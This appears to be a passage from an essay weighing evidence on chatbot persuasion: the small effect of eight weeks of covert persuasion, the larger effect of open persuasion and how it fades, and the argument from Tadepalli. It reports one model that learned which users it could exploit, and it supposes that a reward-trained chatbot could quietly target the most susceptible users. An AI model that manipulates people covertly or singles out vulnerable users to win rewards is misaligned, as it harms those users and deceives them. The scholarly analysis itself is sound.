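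Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The covert effect is about as large as the 0.027 reduction in polarisation from Stray and colleagues' alternative feeds, although the two studies measured different attitudes.

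This counts against the strongest form of the convergence account, in which a capable system can easily reshape people without their noticing. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation, so experiments that assign people to one probably overstate the danger to democracy. A chatbot's influence in practice would then depend partly on how companies design it and what people choose to discuss with it, as the sociotechnical account implies.

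Even open persuasion tends to fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), chatbots initially moved people's views by 12.9 points and expert human persuaders by 7.3. When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the effects had fallen to 1.9 and 0.4 points. If the 21-point effect shrank in the same proportion, about 3 points would remain. A learner that counts rewards over a few hours could benefit from the full initial effect, but one that counts them over months would gain much less.

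Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong persuasive effects found in studies have not carried over to the real world, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can use the technology. This evidence concerns deliberate campaigns, and successful covert ones would be hard to detect. It also doesn't cover changes in taste, such as a growing interest in cooking videos. Tastes may be easier to change than political views, and changing them may be more useful to a recommender.

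The chatbot in the eight-week experiment was built to argue against people's views, whereas Williams and colleagues' model learned from its results which users it could exploit. Velez and colleagues found that covert persuasion had an average effect of 1 point, but the average would be the same if 2% of users moved by 50 points and everyone else stayed unchanged. Their average therefore doesn't rule out that a chatbot rewarded for changing minds could learn to find such users and concentrate on them.
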